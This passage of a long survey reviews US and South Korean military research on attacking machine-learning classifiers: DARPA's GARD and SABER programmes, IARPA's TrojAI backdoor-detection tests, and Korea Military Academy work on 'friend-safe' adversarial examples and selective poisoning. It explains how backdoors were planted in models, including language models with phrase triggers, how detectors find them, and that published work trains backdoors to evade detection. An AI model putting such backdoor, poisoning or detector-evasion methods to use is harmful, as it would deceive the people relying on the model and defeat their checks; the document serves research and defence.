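The 2021 release included APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical attacks on object detectors that use a printed patch placed in the scene. It also included a set of defences from Google that were already known to be broken. Each defence follows a common idea, and researchers practise evaluating defences by finding out why it fails.

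Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, said he had taken the approach from cryptography, where letting outsiders try to break a system has improved the technology. The comparison is a good argument for testing defences in public, but it does less to settle whether publishing attacks helps an enemy, because classifiers have no defence comparable to the ciphers that withstand open attack.

DARPA also reported that researchers often believed a defence worked against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. GARD's teams were meant to overcome this problem. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. In the first phase, the team tried to improve object detectors by using coherence in space, time and meaning. For example, a detector that reports a bus in one video frame and a tank in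 the next has probably made a mistake.

GARD's clearest public result is a better way of testing defences. It is harder to establish how well its own defences worked. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but he gave no figures in the remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the public tools but no scores against the 2019 targets. Restoring 95 per cent of lost accuracy against broad classes of attack would have come close to solving the problem, which NIST's 2025 taxonomy still treats as open.

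### From DARPA to the Pentagon's AI office

Turek also announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI throughout the Defense Department. He said the office could adapt them to military needs. By then, DARPA was winding down the programme. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025.

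The funding notes in the software confirm this transfer. Two Six Technologies acknowledges two military contracts in its *Armory-library*, the successor to the original Armory. One is a DARPA contract with a number from fiscal year 2020, and the other is a fiscal year 2023 Army contract for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), the CDAO's set of tools for testing AI.

IBM made a version of ART, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), for the same set. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* gives drones and surveillance as examples of its intended military uses. *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a selected subset of ART's methods, with guides for people who test models. IBM has also made HEART's code public.

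These records come close to proving military use. They show that a defence office took over tools from an open programme and paid for versions suited to its own testing, but not that any drone or weapon contains a defence GARD developed. The arrangement also has a disadvantage for the Pentagon, since an opponent can download the same tools.

### SABER and tests on real equipment

GARD's rules kept military equipment out of its tests, so the programme could not show whether the attacks would work on such equipment in the field. DARPA took up this question in its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA's announcement of SABER, pointed out that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model. Nathaniel Bastian,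 the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said that soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure".

It is not clear how long DARPA had been planning such a programme. Soon after the release of GARD's tools, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* mentioned, without naming it, a related programme that would deal more specifically with the military. DARPA announced SABER about three years later, so the two may not be the same.

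DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months trying to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine months trying to make autonomous drones with rotors fail their missions. The last two months are for writing up the lessons. DARPA told applicants to budget for trips to Seattle and West Point, where the exercises would take place.

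Contractors develop the attack tools and combine them into a single toolkit. Other research teams supply vehicles and drones they have already built. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. The systems under attack are ones the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*. The attacks target models that interpret data, such as classifiers and object detectors, and DARPA excluded generative models.

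While GARD's scores reward a defence for restoring performance, SABER's reward the red team for destroying it quickly and cheaply:

effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money that the attack takes, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. If P is 0.6, T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, and the weights are equal, the weighted sum is 0.5 and the effectiveness is 2. DARPA wants this figure to rise by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise, in this case to 2.8.

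With equal weights, the formula gives a score of 3 to an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and does no damage, which is better than the score of the attack in the example. DARPA has left the weights open, so it can reduce this problem by giving more weight to performance. Bastian (2025) also makes a slip in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the slides he showed to applicants. He proposes 1 divided by the effectiveness as a stand-in for a system's security risk, but that number gets smaller as attacks get stronger, so a low value would mean high risk.

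### Attacks without defences

SABER does not develop defences, despite the word "Securing" in its name. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers applicants' questions, states that the programme wants vulnerability assessment but "is not interested in defense". The red team will report its findings to the owners of the vehicles and drones, but making those systems more robust is outside the programme.

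Looking for weaknesses in one's own equipment is still defensive. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian as saying that the Army needs to trust unmanned vehicles before it puts them into formations with soldiers, and that thorough red teaming is part of this.

An applicant asked whether SABER would cover ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, and DARPA replied in a single sentence that this was "certainly within scope". A contractor could therefore propose counter-AI methods for use against an enemy and expect DARPA to consider them. The reply does not commit DARPA to building an anti-drone weapon, however, and neither of the planned exercises involves a foreign drone.

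The organisations that DARPA hopes will take over the results fit both purposes. They include the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which has an obvious use for a red team, and US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations as well as defending military networks. In the SIGNAL Media interview, Bastian also named the National Security Agency as a partner. An attack that works on an American drone may work on a similar foreign one, so the red team's toolkit could serve either purpose, whatever DARPA intended.

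### Approval before publication

In 2025 DARPA restricted publication across the whole of SABER from the start, because it expected that fundamental research could not meet the programme's goals, or that the work was likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing technologies critical to defence. GARD's solicitation had almost the same test for restricting publication, but in 2019 DARPA expected it to apply rarely, if at all.

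Contractors need DARPA's permission before they publish any information or results relating to SABER. This pre-publication review happens before a researcher submits a paper to a journal or conference, and it also covers universities that work as subcontractors. One applicant asked whether they could do fundamental research without publication limits, as GARD had allowed, and DARPA answered that any publication would require review and approval.

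DARPA also calls SABER a "Secret collateral program". Secret is the middle of the three main US classification levels, and "collateral" means that the ordinary rules for classified information apply, without the extra controls of a special access programme. But DARPA expects some of the work to be unclassified and some to be controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not classified. In one of its answers, DARPA said that a good amount of the research between exercises could probably take place in unclassified settings. That research also needs permission to be published, so unclassified results may go unpublished too.

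Outsiders cannot check exactly what is classified, because DARPA set this out in a security classification guide that is itself controlled information and went only to eligible organisations that asked for it. The slides from the meeting for applicants are marked as approved for public release.

SABER's rules on participants are also stricter than GARD's. Each main contractor must be a US organisation able to handle Secret material, with at least three US citizens who hold Secret clearances in key management posts. The solicitation bars non-US organisations and individuals, though DARPA said in its answers that permanent residents could do limited work away from the classified and controlled parts. Anyone who attends the exercises needs a Secret clearance.

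DARPA was willing to fund GARD through grants and cooperative agreements as well as procurement contracts. For SABER it offered only procurement contracts and "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements outside the usual purchasing rules. This suggests closer military direction of SABER, though GARD's testbed was also built under a contract.

There is a good case for keeping the results of the exercises secret. They will amount to a list of weaknesses in equipment that American soldiers may soon depend on, and publishing it before anyone had fixed them would directly help an opponent. The case for keeping the tools secret is weaker. DARPA told applicants that it wants attacks that work against a variety of systems. Some of these attacks might also threaten civilian vehicles and drones, whose makers will learn about them only if DARPA approves.

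SABER nevertheless draws on open research. The advance notice of January 2025, which survives as GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025), cites four public papers, starting with the 2014 paper in which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method. DARPA also asks its contractors to survey existing techniques and keep adding new ones. The programme can therefore use published research freely, although its own results need permission before release.

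### The contracts so far

DARPA told applicants to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts began on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems, a defence company, won one worth $3,888,370, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin won another worth up to $4,699,075, according to *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of government contracts. Both run until the end of January 2028.

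A third award became public on 4 May 2026, when the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware's partner is Scientific Systems Company, which works on autonomous systems. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. DARPA had said from the beginning that it expected to make several awards. HigherGov counts 51 bids.

If the contractors are keeping to the schedule in the solicitation, the exercise with the ground vehicle began in June 2026 and will last until February 2027, and the drone exercise will follow from March to November 2027. The vehicle may come from RACER, a DARPA programme for driverless off-road vehicles. One applicant assumed so in a question, and DARPA's answer did not correct the assumption but did not explicitly confirm it either. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reported in January that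 RACER had finished its final tests and was ready for military use, which would fit the schedule.

### What outsiders can still learn

When a sponsor controls publication, the number of papers is a poor measure of its research. SABER could be active and still produce few or no public papers, and any that do appear will be ones DARPA was willing to release. Outsiders have to rely more on the administrative documents a programme produces before and during the work.

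The solicitation is the best source on a programme's purpose and rules. Companies use it to decide whether to bid and what to charge, so DARPA has a practical reason to make it accurate and specific. SABER's solicitation gives the timetable, the types of system to be attacked, the measure of success and the limits on publication. However, it is a plan, and DARPA may depart from it, as it already has with the starting date.

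Question-and-answer files are often more revealing than solicitations, because applicants ask about awkward cases that a solicitation leaves out and the agency has to reply in writing. DARPA's answers for SABER show its lack of interest in defences and its willingness to consider attacks on enemy drones. The answers are short, however, and the agency can decline to give details. DARPA replied "No" when an applicant asked for more detail about how the drones would resist electronic warfare.

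Award notices show who is being paid and how much, but they seldom describe the work. The BAE notice, for instance, mostly gives reasons for choosing a contract that reimburses the company's costs. The official version was due to move to the government's archive ten days after it appeared, so copies on commercial sites are useful, though they can mislead. DARPA says SABER is not fundamental research, but HigherGov lists the Lockheed contract under "basic research" procedures. That label refers to how DARPA invited bids and does not mean that the work is open or academic.

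Press reports and company announcements need the most careful reading because they can present attack research as defensive. The headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) presents the contract as defensive, but the article describes developing counter-AI techniques. The summary above Kitware's announcement likewise refers to techniques "to protect against advanced adversarial attacks". Further down, the company says it is leading the development of attack techniques for the physical world, which is closer to what DARPA asked for.

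The contract numbers in award notices may also help readers to recognise SABER's papers, if any appear. Lockheed's contract is HR001126CE029 and BAE's is HR001126CE030. A paper with either number in its acknowledgements should have passed DARPA's review, in which the agency could decide what to leave out.

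## TrojAI: an intelligence agency's public tests for hidden backdoors

GARD covered backdoors among other threats, but the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, devoted a whole programme to them, TrojAI. IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not the armed forces. However, according to GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019), the Army Research Office, which also helped to pay for the black-box attack paper, was investigating the problem alongside IARPA.

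### Models from an untrusted supplier

Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that IARPA asked companies to comment on the idea in December 2018. IARPA invited proposals in May 2019, and the teams started work in 2020. It planned a two-year effort but extended it in 2022, and the last set of test models dates from December 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2026. Kristopher Reese managed the programme.

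TrojAI assumed that the customer receives a finished model and knows little or nothing about the data it was trained on. This is common. Kiran Karra, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped run the tests, told the laboratory's press office that the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them ready-made. Even people who train their own models usually take some data from elsewhere. The customer therefore has to look for a backdoor in the model itself, without knowing what the trigger is or whether there is one.

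IARPA uses a military example to illustrate the danger. The programme's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, describes a classifier that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could plant a backdoor that makes it label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) repeats the example. An older version of the web page, IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, used a civilian example, in which a self-driving car reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

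IARPA's soldier classifier is a hypothetical example. The backdoor as described would be easy to notice, because most uniforms carry patches and the classifier would mislabel many ordinary soldiers in routine tests. A practical attacker would choose one unusual patch and have troops wear it only when they wanted to pass as civilians. The example shows more openly than most research papers what an intelligence agency or an army might want a classifier to do. The image classifiers in TrojAI's early rounds, however, identified traffic signs.

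### Test rounds on hidden models

Four organisations built and ran the tests: the standards institute NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Each round of tests covered one kind of task. For the first round, in June 2020, the organisations prepared 1,200 image classifiers. They gave 1,000 to the competing teams as training material and kept 100 for testing and 100 in reserve.

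Each team wrote a detector, a program that examines a model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. The team sent its detector to NIST, which ran it on the hidden test models, on machines with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams therefore could not inspect the test models by hand. NIST used the reserve models to check whether a team had gradually tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

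In all, the evaluators trained 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Of these models, 6,790 were image classifiers and 918 were object detectors. The rest, including 194 large language models, handled text, recognised malicious software or steered simulated agents.

For the early image rounds, the evaluators pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. In many models the polygon worked on only one class of sign. The evaluators trained these models with the polygon on other signs too, but kept those signs' correct labels, so that the model learned to respond to the combination of sign and polygon. Some triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, and others were photo filters over the whole image. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could make an object disappear. One model missed a zebra with a patch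 on it but found all the other zebras in the picture.

The programme at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply. For example, a detector that gives a clean model a 99.9 per cent probability of having a backdoor scores 6.9 on that model. In the August 2020 image round, Indiana University's detector averaged 6.19, far worse than if it had always answered "50 per cent", although it was better than chance at telling clean models from backdoored ones.

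Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding backdoors. The programme then changed its main measure to the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Indiana detector's AUC was 0.71.

### Weight analysis

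The teams settled on two main ways of finding a backdoor. One is weight analysis, in which the detector computes statistics from the weights of each layer, such as their average, spread and largest values, without running the model. It then passes these statistics to a simple classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

A backdoor can leave a trace in a classifier's weights, and researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have a method for finding it. If a trigger works on every kind of image, the classifier must assign images of all the other classes to the target class whenever they contain the trigger. Training tends to achieve this by building up large positive weights leading to the target class in the last layer. The method adds up these weights for each class and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between a suspicious value and its nearest neighbour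 by the range of all the values. If five classes have totals of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.8, the gap is 2.6 and the range is 2.9, so Q is about 0.90. With five values, statisticians commonly treat the suspicious value as an outlier if Q is above 0.71, so the fifth class is probably the target of a backdoor.

Weight analysis is fast, and on small models it can be very accurate. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley reached an AUC of 0.99 on classifiers of malicious PDF files. Larger models are harder to check, because a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes spread over millions of weights. Weight analysis also needs enough example models that resemble the suspect one, and a customer who has bought a single model may have none.

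### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the detector tries to reconstruct the trigger. It takes clean images of one class and uses gradients to search for a small patch that makes the model assign all of them to another class. This is essentially an adversarial attack that defenders carry out on their own model. The detector repeats the search for other pairs of classes, and if a surprisingly small patch works for one pair, the model probably has a backdoor.

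The search takes a lot of computing. In the August 2022 object detection round, a detector had ten minutes for each model, while existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few minutes by first selecting the most likely pairs of classes and then dropping unpromising candidates during the search.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially on the larger models of the later rounds, but in their figures the better method varied by round. In the September 2022 image classification round, weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.99 and trigger inversion 0.86. In the August 2022 object detection round, both reached 0.96. In the next object detection round, in February 2023, the Berkeley institute's weight analysis reached 0.75 and the Purdue team's trigger inversion 0.93.

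The first of the two object detection rounds used two model designs and a single set of images, so a classifier trained on the example models was tested on similar ones. The second used more designs and several sets of images. A version of weight analysis that scored 0.96 in the first round scored 0.52 in the second, hardly better than guessing.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion often finds a "trigger" in a model that nobody has tampered with. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as labelling any animal on grass a cow, and a patch that exploits such a shortcut can change the label just as a planted trigger does. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, were a major source of false alarms throughout the programme.

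The Purdue team partly solved this problem with a method that identifies which internal features distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks whether the reconstructed trigger merely imitates those features. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is natural, but one that works through an unrelated feature is suspicious. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 per cent, and that of a scanner from SRI International, an IARPA contractor, by 2 to 15 per cent.

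A patch's success rate alone cannot show whether an object detector has a planted backdoor or a natural weakness. Patches that exploit natural weaknesses can work more than half the time, while the Purdue team's reconstructions of real triggers sometimes worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The evaluators tried to make the task fairer by training their models to resist ordinary adversarial examples, which real suppliers may not do.

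An enemy who discovers a natural trojan in a targeting system can exploit it as well as one he planted, so the distinction matters less in combat than in a legal dispute. A customer who accuses a supplier of sabotage needs to show that someone planted the weakness on purpose, and a positive result from one of these detectors would be poor evidence of that.

### New tasks, weaker backdoors and language models

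Most detectors worked best on the kind of model they were built for. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three consecutive image-classification rounds on models from the other two. A detector that the chip designer ARM developed with the University of California, San Diego, did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue team's later detectors carried over better. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work each time. Even within a task, small differences in how a model was trained, such as the number of passes through the data, could make a detector less accurate.

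The evaluators also tested backdoors that work only some of the time. These would suit an attacker who gets many chances, such as when many vehicles pass the same camera. On a set of question-answering models, these weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. On large language models, four teams had scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but when the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst was about as good as guessing.

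Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but two features of the April 2024 test set help explain the perfect scores. It contained only 12 models, and the evaluators had used fixed phrases as triggers. A model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given the first, which revealed the backdoor. In a later round, the evaluators used a subtler backdoor that made the model answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product.

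"Obsolete" is therefore more a forecast than a test result. It concerns models much larger than the programme's biggest, which had 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The forecast is plausible because a detector cannot try every possible sentence. The programme itself showed that detectors can find crude backdoors in fairly small language models and may miss weaker ones.

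### Removing a backdoor

From 2022 IARPA also wanted methods of repairing a compromised model, since throwing away an expensive one is wasteful. The evaluators scored a repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × C′/C

A and A′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs before and after. A repair that cuts the trigger's success from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model the first term counts as 1, so only a loss of accuracy on normal inputs lowers the repair's fidelity.

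SRI did very well on image classifiers, with a best fidelity that Reese and colleagues give as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Its method leaves the backdoor in the model and corrects the model's internal signals as it processes each image. The trigger still worked about 7 per cent of the time. SRI had trained the system on backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier round, an advantage that a customer facing an unknown attacker would not have.

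Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66 per cent of the time. An entry under the name of NIST's sample code scored 0.45. Another team cut the trigger's success rate to about 40 per cent, but its repaired models scored 25 per cent on a test with four choices per question, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed. It is probably still safer for a military buyer to reject a model that tests positive, if another is available.

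### Who did the work

The final report lists about 70 authors, none of whom gives an armed force as an employer. Of the 33 on the research teams, 26 are from seven universities, including Purdue, Indiana and Boston University. The other seven work for ARM, the Berkeley institute, SRI and Peraton, a government contractor. These four organizations held the main contracts, and most of the university researchers worked under them.

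The defence connections are easier to find among the evaluators. Sandia is one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The Department of Defense funds the Software Engineering Institute under contract FA8702-15-D-0002, according to a footnote to the contributions of the institute's authors, who otherwise look like ordinary university employees. NIST, which ran the leaderboard, is a civilian agency. The Army Research Office appears in the 2019 press report but not in the author list, so a reader who checked only the authors' employers would miss it.

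An appendix lists 127 publications by the research teams and evaluators, 70 of them from 2023 and 2024. The number is only a rough measure of TrojAI's output. Reese and colleagues say the list is incomplete. Three entries were still awaiting publication, and some have no obvious connection with backdoors, such as a paper on recurrent neural networks with time-delayed feedback.

More than 20 of the titles describe attacks. The attacks include backdoors for search tools that programmers use, a way of impersonating people to face recognition systems, and a method of training a backdoored model so that trigger inversion has trouble finding the trigger. GARD barred its teams from developing new attacks, while TrojAI's researchers published a way around their programme's most successful kind of detector. Publishing it helps defenders, who need to know when a detector will fail, but it also shows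 attackers how to avoid detection. Reese and colleagues do not discuss this trade-off.

### Releasing the compromised models

IARPA's TrojAI programme needed many backdoored models for researchers to learn from, but real ones were not available, so the evaluators planted backdoors in about half of the 19,264 models. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories.

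The programme released at least the training sets, which contain 8,770 models. These pose little direct danger, because nobody is likely to install a classifier of artificial traffic signs in a car or drone, and the method for planting a simple backdoor had been public since 2017. In 2020, researchers at the Applied Physics Laboratory also published an open-source tool for planting backdoors, which would help a beginner more than any of the finished models.

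A skilled attacker has more to gain from the detectors. NIST's leaderboard accepts only detectors, so nobody can submit a model to test whether a new backdoor would be missed. But some of the teams have published their code. An attacker can run it privately, use the released models to check that it works, and adjust a backdoor until the detector misses it. A buyer who relies on a published detector should assume that a capable supplier has already tested backdoors against it.

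Secrecy would have had its own drawback, because outsiders could not have checked the results or built on them. IARPA wanted their help, and Reese told IARPA in 2024 that researchers with unusual detection methods were welcome to test them. In *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, he said the programme was affecting the science before it had finished. The final report is more modest. In it, Reese and his co-authors write that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", though they add that researchers around the world used the datasets.

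At least five of the seven entries on the leaderboard for repairing language models came from the programme's own contractors or used NIST's sample code. To enter, an outside team had to name a contact at its institution, package its software to NIST's specification and wait for the server to report any errors, whereas anyone could download the models and publish a paper without asking NIST for anything.

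There is less evidence that the detectors reached the intelligence agencies IARPA wanted them for. The final report's section on commercial and governmental impact covers risks and recommendations but mentions no agency that has adopted a detector. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI "is ending too soon" and that other programmes at DARPA and IARPA are looking to continue the work.

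## The Korea Military Academy and attacks that spare friendly classifiers

A group of South Korean researchers openly proposes using attacks on classifiers against an enemy, whereas American agencies mostly present such attacks as a danger to their own systems. The group's central figure, Hyun Kwon, graduated from the Korea Military Academy in Seoul, which trains army officers, and now runs the academy's AI research centre. Since 2017 he and colleagues at the academy, the science university KAIST and elsewhere have published attacks that fool an enemy's classifier while a friendly classifier still labels the same input correctly. They call such inputs "friend-safe" or "selective" adversarial examples.

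### The friend-safe attack

Kwon, Hyunsoo Yoon and Daeseon Choi introduced the idea in *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network* (2017). Adversarial examples made to fool one classifier often fool others, so an army that uses them near its own troops may fool its own equipment too. *One-Pixel Adversarial Example that Is Safe for Friendly Deep Neural Networks* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an altered left-turn sign on a battlefield, which an enemy's self-driving vehicle would read as a right-turn sign while a friendly vehicle would still read it correctly.

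An ordinary attack looks for a small change that makes one model err. The friend-safe attack adds a condition for a second model. In its simplest form, the algorithm tries to make this sum as small as possible:

total = D + E + F

D is the size of the change to the image. E measures how strongly the enemy's model still favours the correct class, and is zero once that model misclassifies the image. F measures how strongly the friendly model favours a wrong class, and is zero as long as that model is right. The attacker can weight the terms differently, or redefine E so that the enemy's model has to choose a particular wrong class.

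Suppose the enemy has a two-pixel classifier with weights 3 and −4 and constant 0.7, and the friendly side has one with weights 4 and −3 and constant −0.5. Both label an image "tank" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. For an image with pixel brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.5, the enemy's score is 0.5 and the friendly score is 0.4, so both classifiers label it "tank". Let D be the length of the change to the image, E the enemy's score if it is above zero, and F the amount by which the friendly score falls below zero.

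| Change to the two pixels | Enemy's score | Friendly score | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.061 and +0.082 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0 and +0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The change in the second row is almost the smallest that fools the enemy model, but it also fools the friendly one. The change in the third row is slightly larger and has the lowest total, because the enemy model classifies the image as a truck while the friendly model still classifies it as a tank. This change works because the friendly model gives the second pixel less weight. If both sides used the same model, no change could fool one side without fooling the other.

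### Results on digits, photographs and gait

Kwon, Yoon and Choi tested the attack on MNIST's handwritten digits. The enemy's model misclassified every altered digit, while the friendly model classified them all correctly. The average change had a length of 2.18 when the attacker chose the wrong answer in advance, and 1.53 when any wrong answer counted as success. Turning five of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white would give a length of about 2.2, though the attack can spread the change over the whole image.

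*Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) added tests on CIFAR10, a public set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both rates were again 100 per cent. The changes to the photographs had average lengths of 49.02 and 27.61. These figures are not comparable with those for digits, because a colour photograph contains about four times as many numbers as an image of a digit, and the researchers apparently measured its brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

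Sparing the friendly model seems to require only slightly larger changes to the image. *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) also reports results for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that ignores friendly models. When any wrong answer would do, that attack needed average changes of 1.40 on digits and 27.41 on photographs, compared with 1.54 and 27.61 for the friend-safe attack. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may not have used identical models. The result is plausible, though, because an image with thousands of numbers offers many more ways to affect one model without affecting another than an image with only two would.

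An attacker has far fewer options when only one pixel may change. In the one-pixel experiment, the attack produced a chosen wrong answer for 13.5 per cent of photographs and any wrong answer for 26.0 per cent, compared with 15.0 and 33.5 per cent for an attack that did not try to spare the friendly classifier. With five pixels, the rates rose to 20.5 and 52.0 per cent. The two classifiers had the same 34-layer design and were trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so even very similar classifiers can classify a carefully altered image differently.

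Kwon and colleagues altered only image files, but they suggest putting the single pixel on a road sign as a sticker. If a 60-centimetre sign filled a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, one pixel would cover a square of the sign about two centimetres wide. However, a vehicle's camera takes far more detailed pictures, and the sticker's position in them shifts as the vehicle moves.

The friendly system was less accurate in an experiment on gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk. The attack in *Toward Selective Adversarial Attack for Gait Recognition Systems* (Kwon, 2023) fooled the enemy's system 98.5 per cent of the time, while the friendly system identified people correctly 87.3 per cent of the time. The friendly system therefore misidentified about one person in eight, though it might have got some of them wrong without the attack. A commander would probably find this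 error rate hard to accept in a system that separates soldiers from intruders.

### Hiding nuclear facilities from a drone

An army might also want an enemy's model to fail on only one kind of object. *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Network to Induce Fine-Grained Recognition Error* (Kwon, Yoon and Park, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who wants to stop a drone from recognising nuclear facilities. The poisoning attack is meant to preserve the drone classifier's accuracy on other classes, so that the developer has less reason to suspect anything.

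Kwon, Yoon and Park (2019) describe the procedure in *Selective Poisoning Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, the longer journal version. The attacker alters images of the chosen class in many small steps, 400 for each digit and 6,000 for each colour photograph, and adds them to the genuine training data. The model then learns from the mixture. The researchers used digits, colour photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but no images of nuclear facilities.

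Accuracy on the chosen class fell to 43.2 per cent for digits, 41.7 per cent for clothing and 55.3 per cent for colour photographs. The researchers say the other classes kept their accuracy, but this is only roughly true. Total accuracy on digits was 89.7 per cent, so with ten classes of about equal size, the other nine must have averaged about 95 per cent. A similar unpoisoned network in the group's 2018 work on random wrong answers scored 99.25 per cent. On colour photographs, total accuracy was 80.9 per cent, against 91.24 per cent for a similar unpoisoned network, a loss of about ten points that a developer could well notice.

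The poisoned classifier would also be a poor way to hide a nuclear plant. It still recognises 43.2 per cent of images of the chosen class, and a drone can photograph the plant repeatedly because it doesn't move. If the errors were fully independent, which is unrealistic, the classifier would recognise the plant in at least one of three pictures 82 per cent of the time. The attacker also needs access to the enemy's training data. In 2018 Kwon and colleagues had themselves called attacks on finished models more realistic because training data is difficult to access.

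### The same idea on new kinds of data

From 2019, Kwon and his co-authors applied the distinction between friend and enemy to new kinds of data. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* covers faces. *Selective Audio Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Speech Recognition System* describes a hypothetical recorded message that an enemy's wiretapping device mistranscribes but a friendly device transcribes correctly. Later papers cover text, backdoors and the brain signals that some disabled people use to spell words.

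The work continued in 2025, when Kwon and Baek's *Targeted Discrepancy Attacks* extended it to graph neural networks, which classify data arranged as networks, such as links between people or documents. Kwon then published a version for video in April and, with two co-authors, one for three-dimensional scans in October. The October paper's title describes the altered scans as "comrade-secure". Kwon and Baek published a black-box version in November. In February 2026, a paper by Kwon on video addressed the related problem of making two models give different wrong answers.

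At least a dozen of Kwon's papers concern attacks that spare a chosen model. They are a small part of his output. He published 84 papers in international journals between November 2017 and February 2026. Many of the others have no obvious military use. He has co-written papers on measuring clothes, predicting the toxicity of chemicals and detecting malicious web addresses. In the same month as the 2026 video paper, he published one on sorting patients by urgency and another on planning routes across a battlefield.

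### Who wrote the papers and who paid

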